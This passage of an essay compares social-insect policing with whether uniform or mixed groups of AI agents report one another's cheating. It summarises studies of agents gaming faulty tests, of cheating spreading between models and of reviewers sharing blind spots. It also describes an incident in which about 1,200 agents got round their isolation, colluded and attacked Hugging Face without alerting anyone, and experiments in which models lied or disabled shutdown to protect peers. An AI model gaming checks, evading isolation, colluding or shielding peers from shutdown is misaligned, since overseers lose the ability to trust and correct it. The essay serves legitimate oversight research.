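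The definition covers punishment and egg eating, but also choosing better partners, feeding helpful microbes and the suicide of damaged cells. Inheriting mitochondria (the parts of a cell that release energy from food) from only one parent also counts, if this evolved to limit competition between different mitochondria. Ågren explains some of this breadth in a blog post about the paper, also titled *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*. The project grew out of a 2015 symposium on cooperation without kinship, whose organisers at first expected shared interests to be the main explanation. They came to think enforcement was often more important, then extended the argument to families.

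Engelhardt and Taborsky (2020), in *Broad definitions of enforcement are unhelpful for understanding evolutionary mechanisms of cooperation*, objected to this use of the word. Ågren, Davies and Foster, replying in the same issue, wrote that Engelhardt and Taborsky agreed that enforcement is central to cooperation, but preferred its everyday meaning, in which an actor uses force to benefit itself at the receiver's expense. Engelhardt and Taborsky also wanted to separate enforcement that harms selfish individuals from incentives that help cooperative ones.

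Ågren and colleagues answered that the everyday definition would include predators and parasites. They also pointed out that harming and helping can have the same effect on evolution. For example, a host can increase the share of useful microbes in its gut by poisoning the others or by feeding the useful ones. That is a good reason to study the two together, but the broad definition makes enforcement easier to find. The claim that enforcement is central to cooperation is therefore less surprising than it would be if the term meant only policing and punishment.

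Egg eating in the honeybee counts as enforcement under either definition, since it benefits the workers who do it and harms the worker that laid the egg. It is less clear whether egg eating in the bumblebee counts, because Ågren and colleagues exclude policing that is only a by-product of competition between workers. A worker who eats a rival's egg just to make room for her own may not be enforcing anything in their sense, even if her behaviour has the same effect on the colony.

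Applying their definition to insects also requires knowing how closely the workers are related. They call a behaviour selfish if it benefits the individual and reduces the fitness of others. When a worker's son replaces a son of the queen, the queen always loses. If the queen has ten mates, the other workers lose too, because the average nephew is less related to them than a brother. If she has one mate and the colony's output does not change, they gain. A worker's egg-laying can therefore be selfish towards the other workers in one colony and benefit them in another, depending on how many males the queen mated with.

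## Whether the same reasoning applies to uniform and diverse groups of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, for example to write and run code, and works with little human direction. Companies increasingly run many agents together. The agents in a group may all run the same model (a uniform group) or run different ones (a diverse group). When one agent cheats on its task, the others may report it, correct its work, ignore it or copy it.

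Copies of one AI model resemble a colony of close relatives, while a mixture of models resembles a honeybee hive whose workers have many fathers. If low relatedness leads insect workers to police one another, agents in diverse groups might police one another more than copies do. Whoever runs the agents could then improve their behaviour just by mixing models.

Social insects already give reasons to doubt such a simple rule. Clonal ants police one another, relatedness does not favor policing in nests with several unrelated, singly mated queens, and policing with a fixed cost spreads only at intermediate relatedness.

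### Shared goals, correlated behaviour and shared blind spots

Relatedness is a single measure, but two AI agents can be alike in at least three ways, and they can be alike in one without being alike in the others.

The closest equivalent of relatedness between AI agents is a shared goal, meaning that the same outcome counts as success for both. Agents that share a goal have less reason to expose cheating that serves it and more reason to stop cheating that harms it. Copies of the same model do not automatically share a goal. If an operator tells each of two copies to get its own code past its own tests, neither gains when the other passes. Agents that run different models do share a goal if the operator rewards them as a team.

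Agents have correlated behaviour if they do the same thing in the same situation more often than they would by chance. Copies that face the same temptation will tend to all cheat or all behave honestly. When they all cheat, no honest agent is left to report it. Uniform groups should therefore have fewer reports and more joint misconduct than diverse ones, even if the agents are indifferent to one another's success.

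Shared blind spots are errors that both agents fail to notice, so neither can correct them, however strong its reason to do so. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a fifth of all faulty solutions. If their misses are independent, both overlook only 4% of the faulty solutions, but if they miss the same ones, both overlook 20% and the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed.

Models from rival companies may have different goals but the same blind spots, because their developers trained them on much the same text. Two copies of one model may also share blind spots, even if they behave quite differently because one is writing code and the other is reviewing it.

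### Why mixing models gives no agent a reason to police

Honeybee workers police because natural selection made them favour the queen's sons over other workers' sons, whereas AI agents get their dispositions from training. A developer can train a model to report all cheating, including by its own copies, or reward it for keeping quiet, regardless of which models it will work with. Agents in a team also don't leave descendants in proportion to how well they do, so there is no selection for policing within the group.

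A group of AI agents also has no automatic equivalent of the queen's sons, whose relatedness to a worker is the same however many males the queen mates with. The operator's goal would have to provide that fixed interest. Mixing models may reduce what the agents have in common, but it doesn't dispose any of them to act as if the operator's outcome mattered apart from the agent's own score.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose that an unreported cheat gains the cheating agent 5 and costs the operator 10, that a report reverses both, and that making the report costs the observing agent 1. Let *s* be the weight the observer gives to the operator's outcome and *g* the weight it gives to the cheating peer's success. Reporting is worthwhile if

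10s − 5g − 1 > 0.

As with bees, the agent need not do this calculation. The weights only describe how it behaves.

| Group | s | g | Net value of reporting | Cheats noticed | Cheats reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, with a stake | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 40% | 0% |
| Diverse, with a stake | 0.5 | 0.2 | +3 | 80% | 80% |
| Diverse, without a stake | 0 | 0.2 | −2 | 80% | 0% |

Mixing models helps the diverse group with a stake because its agents give less weight to the cheating peer's interests but still give weight to the operator's. The equally diverse group without a stake notices just as many cheats, but its agents have no reason to report them.

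The uniform group's silence depends on the assumption that copies value one another's success as much as their own. If *g* is 0.2 for copies too, they report every cheat they notice, or 40% of the total. They also report 40% if *g* stays at 1 but *s* rises to 0.7. A uniform group with a large enough stake therefore polices better than a diverse group with no stake.

Policing could harm the operator if the agents have a stake in the wrong outcome. Suppose a team gets a shared reward whenever its code passes an automated test. Every member then loses if one of them exposes cheating, so the agents have a reason to pressure the honest ones.

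### How mixing changes who is there to report

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, come closest to testing the parallel. They assembled 420 teams, each with three agents running the same model, and repeated the experiment with seven models. Each agent had to write a short function that passed five tests, one of which contradicted the written instructions. It could pass all five only by cheating, for example by writing the faulty test's expected answer into the code. A scripted fourth member posted that it had cheated, posted that it had left the faulty test failing and why, or posted nothing.

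When Agent 4 posted nothing, no agent running Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated, while every agent running GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.6 Flash did. The cheating rates for the other three models were between 78% and 83%.

These rates show what effect mixing models could have even if no agent changed its behaviour. The table compares uniform teams with teams of three different models drawn at random from the seven, on the assumption that each agent cheats independently at its model's usual rate.

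| | Uniform teams | Mixed teams |
|---|---|---|
| All three agents cheat | 51% | 19% |
| Nobody cheats | 29% | 2% |
| Some cheat and some don't | 21% | 78% |

The average number of cheats is the same in both columns, but an honest agent has a cheating teammate to report in about a fifth of the uniform teams and nearly four fifths of the mixed ones.

Whether an agent reports the cheat depends heavily on the model. After Agent 4 admitted cheating, 87% to 97% of the Claude agents disclosed this in their final reports to the user, compared with 0% to 20% of the agents running other models. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't measure its willingness to report, because none of its agents read Agent 4's message. Telling agents that a human auditor would review the team chat made no significant difference.

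Mixing could therefore increase reporting by putting models that report alongside models that cheat. Low relatedness would not cause this increase, because each agent would behave as it does among copies. The high rates for Claude also show that agents in a uniform team can report a peer, but not that they report known copies of themselves, since the instructions did not identify Agent 4's model.

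Ozer and colleagues also ran an exploratory set of 60 mixed teams, each with three agents from three different companies. These teams allow a direct comparison with uniform groups, but the results they give for this comparison are about cheating, not reporting.

| Agent 4's message | Agents that cheated, uniform teams | Agents that cheated, mixed teams |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 60.0% |
| Left the faulty test failing | 55.7% | 65.0% |
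| Cheated | 66.2% | 71.7% |

An honest example reduced cheating in the uniform teams but not in the mixed ones. Each mixed-team figure is based on only 60 agents, so the difference between 60% and 65% is three agents. The mixed teams also contained the seven models in unequal numbers, and GPT-5.6 Sol appeared in only 16 of those teams. The figures, which Ozer and colleagues treat as descriptive, are too weak to show that diversity changes how agents respond to a peer.

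### How cheating spreads between copies and between different models

The correlated behaviour of copies can change with what they see their teammates do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with similar faulty tests. The first 14, with about 16,000 of the 20,000 agents, used only gpt-5.6-luna, so these groups were uniform. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. When a shared record showed that an automated check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

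Warnings reduced cheating, but their timing mattered. In one experiment, a chat message from an honest teammate that named the faulty test and the rule cut the number of cheating agents from 54 to 18 out of 84. In another, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the record left the cheat unlabelled, and 82% did when the record labelled it as accepted. Vaid arranged these warnings, so the results show how well correction works in a uniform group, but not how often copies correct one another unprompted.

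Later experiments tested other models, but none compared uniform teams with mixed ones. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, though these reports were about the task rather than the teammate that cheated.

Different models can also pass cheating to one another. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues trained small open models until they cheated, then gave samples of their code to other models as references. The code cheated by manipulating the program that ran the tests. The table shows how often each model cheated in the same way after seeing ten samples from a retrained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

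| Model that saw the samples | Submissions that cheated |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, without the retraining | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |

The model most like the source hardly ever copied its cheating, while two models from other companies usually did, so similarity between models did not predict whether cheating would spread. Hu and colleagues point out that the smaller models may have been unable to make the trick work. The result is therefore not evidence that copies resist one another's influence.

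They also tested whether the cheating would last after its source was gone. Each new agent saw only the previous agent's code, and every agent after the source ran the same model. On hard tasks, the cheating persisted in several of these chains. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, one kind of cheat became more common, and the code came to include more persuasive justifications for it. Cheating can therefore spread from one member of a diverse group and persist among agents that all run the same model.

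Claude Opus 4.7 copied most of the cheats in one study, while Claude Opus 5.5 copied none in the other. The studies used different tasks and cheats, but knowing which company made a model is still a poor guide to how it will behave in a team.

### Whether different models notice different mistakes

Copies of a model can catch one another's cheats, at least when the cheats are easy to recognise. In one of Vaid's experiments, the reviewer ran the same model as the agents whose code it checked, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. Rejecting the cheats did not prevent more cheating, though. Of the 172 other agents that then saw the cheats in the record, nearly always labelled as rejected, 59 cheated anyway. Egg eating has the same limitation, because it removes workers' eggs but does not by itself stop other workers from laying.

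Hu and colleagues likewise found that code review reduced the number of cheats that agents delivered, whether the agent reviewed its own code or a separate agent did. The separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions, so an operator who counted only the cheats they caught would overestimate how well they worked.

Shared blind spots should matter more for errors that are hard to see. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% expected from random wrong answers. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% expected at random.

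Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A team of the best models from several companies may therefore be less diverse than one would expect from its members.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. Their measure of similarity has the form

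(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In a simple version of the score, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually match on 91%, they exceed chance by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, which gives a score of 0.5. Like relatedness, the score measures only similarity beyond chance. The full measure also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

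Earlier studies had found that models acting as judges favour their own answers. Goel and colleagues tested whether they also favour similar models. Nine models judged written answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although when the questions were multiple-choice, Llama was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B (51% against 41%).

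Shared blind spots can explain much of this apparent favouritism. Kim and colleagues point out that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself. It need not recognise a relative or gain anything from helping one. Neither study examined agents working in groups, so both are only indirect evidence on whether diverse groups police better.

Three other studies do compare uniform and mixed teams directly, but they measure how well the teams solve problems, not how they respond to misconduct. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates a team's effective size, the number of independent agents that would perform as well, which is similar to the effective mating number. As a team grows, its effective size approaches a ceiling.

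| Set of questions | Ceiling, uniform teams | Ceiling, mixed teams |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 1.18 | 1.86 |
| GSM-Hard | 1.74 | 2.85 |
| GPQA | 1.24 | 1.80 |

Mixing raised the ceiling on all three sets, yet even a very large mixed team was worth fewer than three independent agents.

Different opinions help a team only if the agents use them well. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) describes debates between small open models in two mixed pairings. In six of eight comparisons, the mixed team did worse than a uniform team of its better model. On GSM-Hard, a team of Qwen and Llama agents scored 33.7%, while a team of only Qwen agents scored 58.8%. Agents in mixed teams also deferred to their teammates about as often as agents in uniform teams did. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that uniform teams more often failed to recover from errors, while mixed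 teams more often failed to communicate.

Together with the work on correlated errors, these results suggest that diverse teams are modestly better at noticing mistakes. They give no reason to expect agents in diverse teams to be more willing to challenge one another.

### Whether agents shield one another

The largest known case of joint misconduct by AI agents involved a nearly uniform group. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw. About a third of the tasks were impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing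 AI models. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran a single internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they did not report it. METR, which evaluates AI models, searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting humans, but none did. One agent reasoned that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it.

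The agents restrained one another somewhat. They could post a "hold" or a "veto" to stop others from interfering with shared work. In one case an agent asked whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent complied. But most of this policing served the group's own project. Some agents recruited others for experiments that would probably make the recruits fail their own tasks, and pressed reluctant ones to keep their promises.

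This fits the idea that shared goals matter more than similarity alone. The agents had different tasks but a common interest in deceiving the program they thought would score them. METR used other AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these 100, 97 showed an interest in learning about the scorer, while 21 mentioned helping peers or the collective. METR did not have time to check the classifications closely.

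The incident cannot show whether a diverse group would have behaved better, because there was no diverse group for comparison. The 1,200 agents were a selected minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Many of them found the message board while looking for a way to cheat, so agents more inclined to report may never have seen it. Training might also have contributed to their behavior, since one researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain settings.

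METR's investigation may have had a blind spot, because it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts and some of the agents under investigation ran the same model. The reviewing model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive. METR found no instance of the reviewing model lying but could not rule that out.

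Other experiments have tested directly whether models protect one another. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, found that all eight models they tested sometimes acted to save another AI from being shut down, for example by giving false information or disabling the shutdown process, even though nobody had told them to. The models protected cooperative peers more, but they also protected uncooperative ones.

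*Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026) describes a replication with five of the models, in which the effect of cooperation was in the same direction in most scenarios, though its size sometimes differed. In a further test with four models, the peer was either an AI that might be shut down or a human employee who might be fired. The models protected both to a similar extent, which makes loyalty among AI systems a less likely explanation.

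Neither comparison distinguishes copies of the same model from different models. If agents protect whoever has cooperated with them, a diverse team that has long worked together might shield its members as much as a uniform team would. Mixing models would then do little to make agents report one another.

### An experiment that would test the parallel

A proper test would separately vary the mix of models and the agents' stake in the operator's goal. With four models, researchers could form uniform teams of each model and mixed teams with one agent from each. Every model would then appear equally often in both kinds of team, unlike in the mixed teams that Ozer and colleagues ran.

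The simplest way to vary the stake is to tell some agents that the operator needs code that really works, but agents may ignore this. Training two versions of each model would be more reliable. One version would earn a reward when its code passed hidden tests that checked whether the code did the job, and the other when its code passed visible tests that included a faulty one. The hidden tests would have to cover the whole team's code to give agents of the first version a stake in their teammates' work.

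The researchers should also tell some agents that a teammate is a copy and others that it is a different model, regardless of which is true. If the label alone changes how often agents report a teammate, they are treating supposed copies differently. If only the actual mix of models affects reporting, the cause is more likely to be correlated behaviour or shared blind spots.

Each team would come across a planted cheat before its members had finished their own work. The researchers would then measure three outcomes.

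- Reporting is the share of planted cheats that an agent tells the operator about and attributes to the teammate responsible. A complaint about the faulty test would not count.
- Correction is the share of cheats that a teammate removes or persuades the cheating agent to withdraw. The researchers should also count the honest solutions that teammates wrongly reject.
- Joint misconduct is how often every member cheats or helps to hide a cheat, compared with how often this would happen if each agent acted independently at its model's usual rate.

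Afterwards, a fresh agent running the same model should judge the planted code without a teammate. If it recognises the cheat but the agents in the team say nothing, blind spots in the model cannot explain their silence.

The test would need many more teams than the existing mixed-team experiment used. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in reporting from 30% to 45%, researchers would need about 160 teams of each kind. To detect a 15-point difference between how much mixing helps agents with a stake and how much it helps agents without one, they would need about 320 teams in each of the four combinations, or 1,280 in all. Ozer and colleagues spent about $51 on model fees for 420 teams, so training the models would probably cost far more than running the teams.

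If the parallel holds, a model with a stake in the operator's goal should report cheating more often in mixed teams than among its copies, but a model with no stake should not. If mixed teams produce more reports while each model's rate stays the same, the increase comes from placing models that report next to models that cheat. If models report more when they have a stake but no more in mixed teams than among copies, operators should focus on how they train agents rather than on how many different models they use.
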